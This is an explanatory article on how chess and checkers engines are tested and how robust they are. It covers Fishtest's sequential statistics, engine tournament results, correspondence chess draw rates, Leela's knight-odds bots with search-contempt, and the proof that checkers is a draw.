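Stockfish's developers test changes with Fishtest, a web application that Gary Linscott wrote. It has run since 2013, and the Chessprogramming wiki compares it to SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to look for signals from other civilizations. A contributor submits a modified copy of Stockfish, and Fishtest sends it to volunteers' computers along with the current version. The two versions play pairs of games from set openings, and each plays White once in every pair. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, the change has to pass a statistical test in two stages, one with fast games and one with slower games.

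By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time, or about a minute per game. It tests more than 10,000 ideas a year, according to Monroe and colleagues. In Fishtest's first 12 months, Stockfish gained 120 Elo and reached the top of the main rating lists.

Volunteers' machines can be faulty, so Fishtest also looks for computers whose results differ too much from everyone else's. It can tune the engine's numerical settings too. It changes many at once by small random amounts, plays the altered versions against each other, and moves the settings towards the winner's.

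### The test statistic

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence as games finish and stops once it is strong enough. The test compares two hypotheses. Under $H_0$ the change gains nothing, and under $H_1$ it gains a small amount chosen in advance. The log-likelihood ratio measures which hypothesis fits the results better:

$$\text{LLR} = \ln \frac{P(\text{results} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{results} \mid H_0)}$$

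Let $\alpha$ be the chance of passing a change that gains nothing, and $\beta$ the chance of rejecting one that gains the chosen amount. The change passes if the LLR climbs to $\ln((1-\beta)/\alpha)$ and fails if it drops to $\ln(\beta/(1-\alpha))$. When both error rates are 5%, the limits are

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -2.94$$

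At the upper limit, the results are 19 times as likely if the change helps by the chosen amount as if it does nothing. Changes that help by that amount reach this limit 95% of the time, so useless changes reach it about 95% / 19 = 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 useless changes, roughly 500 would pass the first stage and 25 would pass both.

NCM's *Dev Builds » 20241113-1934* (2024) records a real example, in which a contributor proposed new settings for Stockfish's search after a tuning run of 190,000 games. In one of the tests that followed, the new version won 14,615 games, lost 14,323 and drew 27,830. These are the results by pair:

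| New version's result in the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Two losses | 3 |
| A loss and a draw | 5,152 |
| Two draws, or a win and a loss | 17,789 |
| A win and a draw | 5,430 |
| Two wins | 10 |

The total number of draws implies that 8,624 of the level pairs consisted of two draws, and in the other 9,165 each version won once. Many of the openings must have strongly favored one color.

This is why Fishtest counts games in pairs. Those wins and losses cancel out in pairs, but they would look like random variation if Fishtest treated the games as independent. In this test, the variance of a pair's average score was 0.0234. Independent games with the same totals would have given 0.0637, so without pairing the test would have needed about 2.7 times as many games.

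For small gains and many games, the LLR is approximately

$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{n\,(s_1 - s_0)(2\bar{s} - s_0 - s_1)}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $\bar{s}$ is the new version's average score per game, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores expected under the two hypotheses, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a pair's average score. The hypotheses in this test were gains of 0 and 2 in "normalized Elo". Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that this scale makes the expected length of a test independent of the draw rate and the openings. Here, 2 points of normalized Elo came to about 0.87 ordinary Elo, so $s_0$ was 0.5 and $s_1$ was 0.501246. The new version scored 0.502572 over 28,384 pairs, which gives

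$$\frac{28{,}384 \times 0.001246 \times 0.003898}{2 \times 0.02341} \approx 2.94$$

and the change passed.

### How many games a small gain needs

Testing a change that really gains 1 Elo takes about 120,000 games on average, if the two hypotheses are 0 and 1 Elo and results vary as much as in the example. A gain of 1 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.14%, so each pair of games adds an average of $0.00144^2/(2 \times 0.0234)$, or about 0.000044, to the LLR. Since 95% of such tests end at 2.94 and 5% at −2.94, the average final LLR is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.000044 gives around 60,000 pairs.

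Testing a gain of 2 Elo against a hypothesis of 2 Elo takes a quarter as many games, or 30,000. Tests take longest when the true gain falls between the two hypotheses. If the hypotheses are 0 and 1 Elo and the true gain is 0.5, a test takes almost 200,000 games on average.

A pass does not show how large the gain is. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, points out that the test only indicates which hypothesis is closer to the truth. The score when a change passes also tends to overstate the gain, because a lucky run can end the test early. The same guide describes tests for changes that should not affect strength, such as code cleanup. For a strong engine, the hypotheses might be a loss of 5 Elo and no loss.

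### Tournaments between engines

Each season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) has a league, a knockout cup, a Swiss tournament and a Fischer random chess event. The Swiss tournament pairs engines with similar scores, and Fischer random chess shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The top two engines in the league play a 100-game superfinal, with two hours per player plus 12 seconds a move in each game. The Chess.com Computer Chess Championship uses faster games, and each edition has separate events with about one, three and ten minutes per player.

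Most of these games would be drawn from the normal starting position, so the organizers choose openings that give one side an advantage, and each engine plays both sides. Jeroen Noomen picked the openings for the 2024–25 superfinal, and My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that the engines had almost no freedom to deviate from them. If an opening is too lopsided, both engines win with the better side, and the result doesn't show which engine is stronger. Followers of the event call such an opening "busted", according to the African Chess Confederation's report on the 2022 superfinal.

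These are Stockfish's results in some of the superfinals it has won, from figures in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

| Season | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (2019) | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 23 (2022) | Leela | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
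| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Stockfish lost 5 games in 2019 and 23 in 2026, but its wins also rose, as one would expect from more lopsided openings. The increase in losses does not mean that it has become easier to beat. If an opening was already lost for Stockfish, perfect play by both sides would also have ended in a loss, so the result is no evidence of an exploit.

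Stockfish won every superfinal, cup, Swiss and Fischer random event that TCEC completed in 2025 and 2026, up to the end of November. Some were close, such as the November 2026 cup final, in which it beat Leela by 12½ to 11½. It also won all the main Chess.com events in those two years. In one semifinal stage in January 2026, it had 30 points from 52 games, ahead of Torch and Reckless with 26½ each and Leela with 23, according to Uski's *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*.

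Leela's wins came earlier. In January 2023 it beat Stockfish 8½ to 7½ in the cup final, with two wins, one loss and 13 draws. It also won Swiss tournaments in February and September 2024, with Stockfish second in both. Monroe and colleagues say each tournament had about 40 engines, so Leela's first place depended on its results against the whole field, not just Stockfish. These results don't resemble an exploit, because Leela beats other engines too.

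Long matches also expose ordinary software faults. In the 2025 superfinal, Leela lost a drawn position on time while shuffling its pieces. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) suggests that a bug in Leela's time management may have been the cause.

### What this testing selects for

Fishtest quickly exposes weaknesses that often come up in games between similar versions of Stockfish. For example, if a programmer reduced the search of unpromising moves too aggressively, the new version would miss tactics that the old one finds, and it would lose games.

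Engine matches can leave a rare weakness unfixed. A commenter on the post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* says that fortress detection has historically not added enough strength in self-play to justify the extra code, but thinks it would be fairly easy to make a version that recognizes fortresses and is slightly weaker overall.

If such a fix saved half a point in one game out of 10,000, the engine would gain about 0.035 Elo, and confirming that gain would take around 100 million games by the same calculation as before. If the extra code also slowed the engine by a tenth of a percent, the engine would lose about 0.2 Elo in fast games, according to the Stockfish project's estimate of how speed affects strength. The fix would then make the engine weaker on average, and Fishtest would reject it.

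But an opponent who knew how to reach the same weakness in every game could gain far more from it. Fishtest would not reveal this, because it only plays one version of Stockfish against another. Both versions could share a losing line like the ones that beat KataGo and play billions of games without entering it.

Testing an engine against different engines helps with part of this problem. In the game where Leela trapped Stockfish's rook, for example, a second copy of Stockfish might also have overrated the rook and not played to trap it. But the two engines are not fully independent, because Stockfish's training has benefited from its collaboration with the Leela project.

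Rating lists cover a much wider range of opponents. One list in *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* (2025) draws on almost 800,000 games of Fischer random chess between 557 programs. Torch is rated 4090, Stockfish 17.1 4081 and Reckless 4077, with error margins of 10 to 13 points, so the three are practically level. Stockfish's lead thus depends on the type of chess and the version tested. But these ratings average results across the whole field, and most of the programs in it are designed to play well against all opponents.

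Some results weakly suggest that an engine's score against one opponent can't be predicted exactly from its scores against the others. In the 2026 TCEC league, Leela scored 50% against Stockfish but failed to reach the superfinal. Reckless reached it and scored 41 points, slightly fewer than Leela's 42½ the year before. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, disregards the 50% because it comes from so few games. The 1½-point difference between the two 100-game matches could also easily be chance.

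### Trying to outplay engines with engines

Top correspondence chess players have been trying for years to beat opponents who use engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, databases and tablebases, and its standard time limit is ten moves in 50 days. A world championship final takes two or three years. Players can run several engines on powerful hardware, study an opponent's earlier games, and explore lines that an engine would dismiss.

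Wins used to be common in world championship correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in 1968 with twelve more wins than losses. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th, played from 2009 to 2011, with six wins and ten draws, according to the crosstable in ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*. Jon Edwards won the 32nd in 2022 by a margin of only two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error, according to Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

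The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins were against the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, who had died during the event. Ten players shared the title. A year later, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026) in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate in many tournaments at about 98%.

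When someone does win a game, the reason is often unrelated to the chess. A forum post on the 32nd final, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, notes that the last-placed player lost several games. The poster checked the closing positions of a couple of them with Stockfish, which rated them even, and guessed that the player had special circumstances. In the thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), Harvey Williamson describes a European final in which one player ran out of time in most of his games.

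Edwards gives examples of how people could still beat engine users a few years earlier. In one game, Edwards played a rook move that led to a winning endgame, though the engines of the time could not search deeply enough to find the win. A published analysis recommended castling instead, and the engines also favored it because it won a pawn, but the opponent could then have drawn the endgame by setting up a blockade. In a 2017 game, Edwards found a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece in a shallow search.

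In the 32nd final, Edwards tried to exploit the engines' weakness in long-term planning. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards planned to maneuver behind fixed pawns until Black had to push a pawn all the way to b3, at which point White's attack would be overwhelming. Getting the pawn as far as b5 took 37 moves. Edwards believed that White could force it further, but not before the 50-move rule allowed a draw. Edwards chose another plan and drew. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards still names long-term planning in fixed structures as the area where computers fall short.

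The ICCF has responded by trying to separate the players. A tournament that began in November 2025 is testing a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar. If a drawn game ends with one side ahead on material, that side gets 3 points and the other gets 1, instead of 2 each. Jef Kaan, replying to Uski in *ICCF tries to value draws*, mentions a trial event with unbalanced openings like TCEC's.

### How close to perfect is this play?

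If the 126 draws in the 33rd final were a random sample, the true share of decisive games would probably be below about 2.4%. So from ordinary openings, a careful player with an engine and days per move almost never loses to a similar opponent. This fits the belief that chess is a draw and suggests that modern engines with plenty of time rarely turn a drawn position into a lost one.

Players can draw without playing perfectly, because a player can make many slightly inferior moves and still draw as long as none of them loses. Most players also rely on the same few engines, so if Stockfish misevaluates a position, both players may accept the error and overlook a win. Some games are also not serious attempts to win. In the 33rd final, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba drew by repetition in 15 moves, and both ended up sharing the title.

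Correspondence players also face a harder task than an attacker would, because they do not know which engine, version or settings the opponent will use for the next move, and the opponent can overrule the engine. A trick that beats one copy of Stockfish every time might therefore never win a correspondence game.

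## What happens when engines give grandmasters extra pieces or moves?

Engines are so much stronger than people that an interesting match now needs odds, a handicap in which the engine starts without a piece or gives up moves. Ordinary engines handle odds badly because they choose moves as if the opponent will make no mistakes. Leela's developers have built versions that allow for mistakes, and in fast games these can start a knight down and still beat the best players in the world. In slow games, an extra knight seems to give a strong grandmaster roughly even chances.

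### Why ordinary engines give odds badly

A program that assumes perfect replies rates almost every line as lost when it starts a knight down, so its ratings give it little basis for choosing a difficult position over a simple one. Suppose one move exchanges queens and gives the opponent a slow, easy win. Another sets a trap with only one way out, but loses quickly if the opponent finds it. An ordinary engine exchanges queens. But if four in ten opponents would fall into the trap and lose, setting it scores an average of 0.4 points a game, while the exchange scores almost nothing.

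Some of the engine's mistakes would be mistakes against anyone. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman has worked on odds play with Rybka, Komodo and Leela in turn. He points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four, so the side with less material should avoid even exchanges whoever the opponent is.

### From pawn odds to knight odds

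When Kaufman joined the Rybka team in 2007, the goal was to give a grandmaster "pawn and move", a traditional handicap in which the stronger side plays Black without the pawn on f7, next to the king. *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) describes the matches that led up to this. Rybka first played eight games as White against Jaan Ehlvest, starting without a different pawn each time, and won 5½–2½. Again starting every game a pawn down, it then beat Joel Benjamin 4½–3½ and drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili. In July 2008 it gave Dzindzichashvili pawn and move for four games, with 30 minutes per player plus 20 seconds a move, and won 2½–1½. In one of the draws, Dzindzichashvili was winning but short of time, and he offered a draw when he couldn't find a way forward.

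For that match, Kaufman set Rybka's "contempt" to 0.6 pawns. Contempt makes an engine treat a draw as a bad result, so Rybka would play on in slightly worse positions where an ordinary engine would repeat moves. Two months later Rybka played Vadim Milov. ChessBase lists two level games, two with pawn and move, and four in which Rybka gave up a rook for a knight.

*Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) reports a 2015 match in which Komodo started two pawns down against Petr Neuman, with 45 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move. After two draws, Neuman won three games in a row by setting up a solid pawn structure, exchanging pieces and outplaying Komodo in the endgame. Gersenson wrote that Neuman had found the machine's "on-off switch". For the last game, Komodo gave only a pawn and the first move, and Neuman lost in 34 moves. Sergei Movsesian, once a top-ten player, lost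 4½–1½ the next month at pawn-and-move and rook-for-knight odds. One of the four handicaps Kaufman announced in *Nakamura vs. Komodo* let Hikaru Nakamura make four moves before Komodo made its first.

A whole knight was still too large a handicap for Komodo. In April 2020 it gave one to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon for six games, at 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. In *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, Kaufman called it the first match slower than blitz in which a grandmaster would take knight odds. Smerdon won 5–1 (Doggers, *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*). *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"* describes a later match with Aleksandr Lenderman, for which Kaufman gave Komodo some compensation for the missing knight. A stronger version, Komodo Dragon, won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 of 21 games at full knight odds.

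### Teaching Leela to expect mistakes

Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss between equal players. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a setting, also called contempt, that adjusts these chances for a difference in rating. The first knight-odds bot, which opened on Lichess in late 2023, assumed a rating of 3300 for itself and 2800 for its opponent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*. With the adjusted chances, positions that would be hopeless against an equal looked playable, and the search could choose between them. The setting did not change the policy, which still suggested moves suited to ordinary chess, so the developers recommended searching at least 10,000 positions a move.

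This worked for a missing knight, but not for every missing piece. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* explains that the standard networks got worse quickly as more pieces were missing, and that missing bishops caused the most trouble. The network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses their absence left in its pawn structure. The developers had already noticed in 2023 that the engine played poorly without bishops that its own pawns would have blocked in, although it played reasonably without a rook and a knight.

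This probably happened because such positions were very rare in the networks' training. A bishop cannot leave its starting square until a neighbouring pawn moves, and opponents seldom capture it there. Knights can jump over the pawns and be captured early, so positions without them are more common. The developers report only their impression of the games, without measurements. Still, this is a clear example of a network that is superhuman in normal chess but fails in positions outside its training. An opponent who starts with equal pieces could rarely exploit this weakness, because capturing a bishop behind unmoved pawns usually requires bringing a knight all the way to the bishop's starting square.

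The next step was to train networks for odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers further trained existing Leela networks on knight-odds games in which the version with contempt played an engine that imitated strong humans. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network has needed 100,000 to 500,000 games. In the same thread, the developer Kolby Mcgowan explains that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to give odds with one colour and play like a person with the other, which helps the search find moves that people tend to answer badly.

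Even these networks played worse if they searched for too long. A longer search found good replies that a person would probably have missed, so the engine abandoned its traps. The developers had to limit the search to about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by limiting only how well the search examines the opponent's replies. For its own moves, Leela still uses PUCT. In a position where the opponent is to move, PUCT chooses the first $n$ visits, and the search then freezes their proportions. Each later visit goes to reply $a$ with probability

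$$P(a) = \frac{n_a}{n}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of the first $n$ visits that went to that reply.

Suppose $n$ is 10, and 8 of the first 10 visits go to a natural capture and 2 to a quiet move that refutes Leela's idea. With further search, Leela's result averages 0.6 after the capture and −0.9 after the quiet move. Ordinary search would send nearly all its later visits to the quiet move, so its estimate would approach −0.9. Search-contempt keeps the 80–20 split, so its estimate approaches 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.3, which leads Leela to set the trap.

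Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. These are the shares of games that Leela won:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The bots adopted the method in February 2025, as Kaufman (2025) announced in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, and Joshi puts the gain against people at about 150 Elo. But a search that underrates the opponent's replies can blunder, so by the end of 2025 the bots divided their visits between the frozen proportions and a normal search that checks for blunders. Mcgowan says the search still eventually refutes its own tricks. One idea for improving the search comes from the attack on KataGo, in which the adversary's search modelled its victim.

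### Results at different speeds

These are the main results of Leela's odds bots against strong players. The times are for each player, plus the seconds added per move:

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4½–9½ |
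| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4½–3½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

Navara played against a standard network using a contempt setting, while Liang played against one trained for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that the two players had almost the same rating. In the games at three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara won four, drew one and lost one, while Liang drew four and lost six. The difference fits the developers' view that the new networks were much stronger, although two short matches with different players are not a controlled test.

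Benjamin was rated about 200 points lower than either of them and still won, because he had an hour per game. Extra time helps the person more, since they start with a winning position and mainly need to avoid mistakes. Leela played most moves in about a second. Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five, according to Kaufman's summary, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Both wins came in the first two games. After the first day, the organisers let Leela search 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, and it scored better from then on, though Kaufman accepts that this may be a coincidence.

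An extra knight is not nearly enough for top grandmasters to match the engine at blitz speed. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost the other 13. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, gives the same result, 14–2 to the engine. Other players from the world's top 50 had won none of their 80 games and scored 4% of the points. With an extra rook, Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven.

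Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* provides the best evidence from slow games. It describes 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players were rated from 1900 to 2463, and prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to try hard. Leela performed at a rating of 2321 while playing up to 12 games at once on one computer. The humans who won simplified into won endgames, and all of them were at least 97% accurate by Lichess' measure. In blitz, the same bot had performed at 2909 against leading grandmasters, almost 600 points higher. Kaufman now estimates that a fair opponent in slow games would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

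The handicap in the March 2026 challenge was larger still: Leela started without its queen, and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore the bot over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player and no added time, Leela scored more than 86% of the points in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed one extra second per move, and Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize after several days. Xiong scored 20–14 overall, including a first day with more losses than wins. The international master Felix Xie had the next-best score, 25–32.

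A second challenge followed on 21 March, in which Leela played without both knights. Each player had three minutes with no added time, and the prize would go to the first player with a positive score and at least ten wins. Kaufman expected that only someone of about Xiong's strength could win the prize. The international master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games with an added second per move.

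### How people exploit the bots

A side that starts a knight down almost certainly loses against perfect play, whatever strategy it uses. Playing for traps therefore doesn't make an odds bot more exploitable in the strict sense, because a best response has nothing more to gain and every strategy has an exploitability of zero. Once the opponent's mistakes have brought the game back to a draw, however, a failed trick can lose a game that sound play would have drawn. The Leela developers have recently made the rook-odds bot search more positions once it is no longer objectively lost.

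But the bots have habits that people can learn to exploit. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the bots to a rock-paper-scissors player who stops choosing at random to beat someone who favours rock. In one example, Leela retreats a knight to a worse square rather than exchange it. People usually don't punish the retreat, though an opponent as strong as Leela probably would.

Leela's tendency to repeat moves is its easiest habit to exploit. It plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it will often accept a draw if the opening goes badly. In Jerusalem, weaker players took these draws, while stronger ones played on. This may be why Leela's performance rating was higher against players rated 2150 or more (2417) than against the whole field.

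An amateur with the Lichess name Catecan, rated 2082 there, took this further in July 2025. In three posted games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, Catecan had White and an extra rook, locked the pawns and mostly moved the king back and forth between two squares. All three games were draws, the longest after 125 moves. Catecan therefore scored half the points, while Nakamura scored about a third at the same odds and speed. This looks a little like the cycle that marks an exploit, because a much weaker player did better against the bot than a much stronger one. However, Nakamura was trying to win, and Catecan's sample is only three games, which Catecan chose to post. With perfect play, the side with the extra rook would also win rather than draw.

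Players can use opening preparation to beat an engine that starts without a knight. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player called ArnieChipmunk explains that the knight-odds bot does not avoid well-known openings, even sharp ones in which a missing knight matters a great deal. The player waited for Leela to open with its king's pawn, steered the game into an old gambit they had once written about, and won after several failed attempts. Even with three extra passed pawns in a rook endgame, the player needed dozens of moves to finish the game.

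Navara prepared more thoroughly. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) reports that Navara played through more than 250 of the bot's games and settled on five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. In the month before the match, the bot had scored 505 points in 551 blitz games without its queenside knight. Navara was far stronger than most of those opponents, so it is hard to tell how much his preparation helped. But his rules resemble the plan Neuman used to beat Komodo three times in a row, and both players gave the engine few chances to create difficulties for them.

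### Who plays the bots, and how fast

Most of the bots' games are casual, and the players are not a random sample. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects results of games on Lichess, suggests that these results may make Leela look too strong. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and make mistakes they would avoid against a person. A commenter adds that players may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts another game. Nakamura planned to play only three games at knight odds but carried on in the hope of a second win.

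Ratings from these games can also differ by over 450 points depending on the scale. The queen-for-knight bot's results at three minutes plus one second a move correspond to about 3040 on Chess.com, 2860 on Lichess and 2580 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation.

Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that blitz proves nothing because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman replies that strong players seldom agree to long games for small prizes, and that secret computer help is harder to detect in slow games. He also expects a bot's performance to fall by several hundred points at long time limits. At the Jerusalem event, the players met in person and had plenty of time. This avoids most of these problems, so the event deserves more weight than the hundreds of thousands of casual games.

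### Odds games and level games

Odds games show roughly how large an advantage an exploit would have to gain. A person who used one to win a knight from an engine in a level blitz game might still lose. This safety margin is smaller in slow games, and probably smaller again for an engine without a network trained for odds. Komodo lost 5–1 to Smerdon even though Kaufman had planned its settings for odds games against people. An ordinary engine that had just lost a knight would choose moves as if its opponent would always reply perfectly, and would probably defend the lost position badly.

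Odds games are weak evidence about whether an exploit exists. A person with an extra knight doesn't need to find a position that the engine misjudges, and does best by exchanging pieces and keeping things simple. The many players who failed to convert an extra piece failed to play accurately under pressure. Their games don't count as failed attempts to find a hidden weakness in the engine that plays level games, which also uses a different network and search from the odds engine.

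Joshi's experiments are more informative about level games, because they include some between two copies of Leela with all their pieces. With ordinary search, 1,000 visits a move and little randomness, about 95% of these games were draws. When both copies froze the opponent's replies after five visits, only about half were draws. If chess is a draw with perfect play, every decisive game contains at least one losing mistake, so freezing replies, which helps Leela win at queen odds, makes it much easier to beat in level games.

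Search-contempt also leads Leela into positions that its own network misjudges. In one of these games, the network rated the position after a pawn advance as level, at 0.004, but deeper search rated it −0.82 for White, close to a certain loss. Joshi calls this a self-adversarial attack and suggests that training on such games could make engines less vulnerable to attacks like the one on KataGo. Joshi proposes a training schedule for this but does not train a network with it or test one against an attacker.

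## What did solving checkers guarantee?

Solving checkers guaranteed that a program can play from the starting position and never lose, whatever its opponent does. Researchers at the University of Alberta finished the proof in 2007. No chess engine has a comparable guarantee, but the one for checkers does not cover every position, faults in the software, or even all the openings that tournament players use.

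### Three kinds of solution

*Solving Checkers*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, uses three definitions from Victor Allis's 1994 doctoral thesis. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved its result under perfect play, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Hex is an example. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board, and one of them always succeeds. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. But this argument does not identify any good moves, so it does not help against an actual opponent.

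A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the proven result from the starting position against any opponent. That strategy's exploitability is zero, which no amount of testing against trained adversaries could establish. (For limit hold'em poker, researchers settled for a strategy whose exploitability is very close to zero.)

A strong solution gives the right result for every position. A program with one can take over a game at any point, even after someone else's mistakes, and get the best result still available. Awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits, is strongly solved, but it has only about $10^{12}$ positions.

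Weak and strong solutions must also run on reasonable computing resources. Otherwise chess would count as solved, because a program could in principle search every line to the end.

### Chinook against Tinsley

Each side in checkers starts with 12 pieces, which move diagonally forward one square at a time. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so.

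The Alberta team began work on its program Chinook in 1989. The 1992 version used alpha-beta search to look at least 19 half-moves ahead on average, and it followed some lines more than twice as far. Its evaluation function added up about two dozen terms. The team set the weights of these terms by hand because automatic tuning gave worse results. Chinook also had an opening book and a database of exact results for every position with up to seven pieces and some positions with eight.

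Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who had lost only five games since 1950. In a 1990 exhibition match, Tinsley won one game and drew the other 13. Schaeffer (1996) recalls in *Marion Tinsley* that he had just made Chinook's tenth move in the decisive game when Tinsley looked up and said "You're going to regret that". Chinook was searching 20 half-moves ahead and rated its position as better. Over the following moves, its evaluation fell to even and then to losing. It would have had to search 60 half-moves ahead to see that the tenth move was a mistake. Even if each extra half-move only doubled the work, 40 more would have multiplied it by about a trillion, so a faster computer would not have helped.

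They played for the world title in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and they drew 33. Schaeffer's game-by-game report gives the reasons for Chinook's losses:

| Game | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 | The opening book contained a weak published line. Chinook later chose a losing move, though a few more minutes of search would have found a draw. |
| 18 | The program stopped responding in a drawn position, and the team resigned. |
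| 25 | A known opening arose in an unfamiliar order, so the book did not apply. Chinook noticed the danger only when it searched 23 half-moves ahead. |
| 39 | Chinook was behind in the match and needed a win. It avoided a line that led to a draw, and lost. |

In games 5 and 7, Chinook underestimated the danger of enemy kings attacking its pieces from behind. Tinsley won game 5 and missed a win in game 7, and the team added a correction before game 13.

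Chinook's draw announcements were not proofs either. Schaeffer estimated that the first announcement in a game was right about 65% of the time, the second 95% and the third 99%. Even the databases contained mistakes. In game 1, Chinook was in trouble until it found a line leading to an ending that its database listed as a draw. After the match, the team discovered that this result had depended on wrong values.

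A rematch in Boston in 1994 began with six draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health and died of cancer the following April. Chinook won the title by forfeit, so the matches never settled which of them was better. Solving checkers would settle that question in one sense, because a perfect program would never lose, while Tinsley occasionally lost.

### Working from both ends

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a proof that starts at both ends of the game. The team worked backward from the end, using the retrograde method that also produces chess tablebases, to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. The eight-piece databases took from 1989 to 1996. The project then stopped until 2001, when newer computers could repeat those seven years of work in a month. The ten-piece databases were ready in 2005 and take up 237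 gigabytes, but they cover less than a ten-millionth of the roughly $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions.

From the start of the game, a program called the proof-tree manager worked forward until its lines reached the databases. It decided what to examine next by using proof numbers. Suppose the aim is to prove that Black can at least draw. When Black is to move, one good move is enough, but when White is to move, the proof needs an answer to every move. The proof number of a position $p$ is the smallest number of further positions that the search might have to settle:

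$$\text{pn}(p) = \begin{cases} \min_c \text{pn}(c) & \text{if Black is to move} \\ \sum_c \text{pn}(c) & \text{if White is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ runs over the positions one move later. An unexamined position counts as 1 and a proved one as 0. If Black can choose between a quiet move that leaves White eight replies and an exchange that leaves White one forced capture, their proof numbers are 8 and 1, so the search examines the exchange first.

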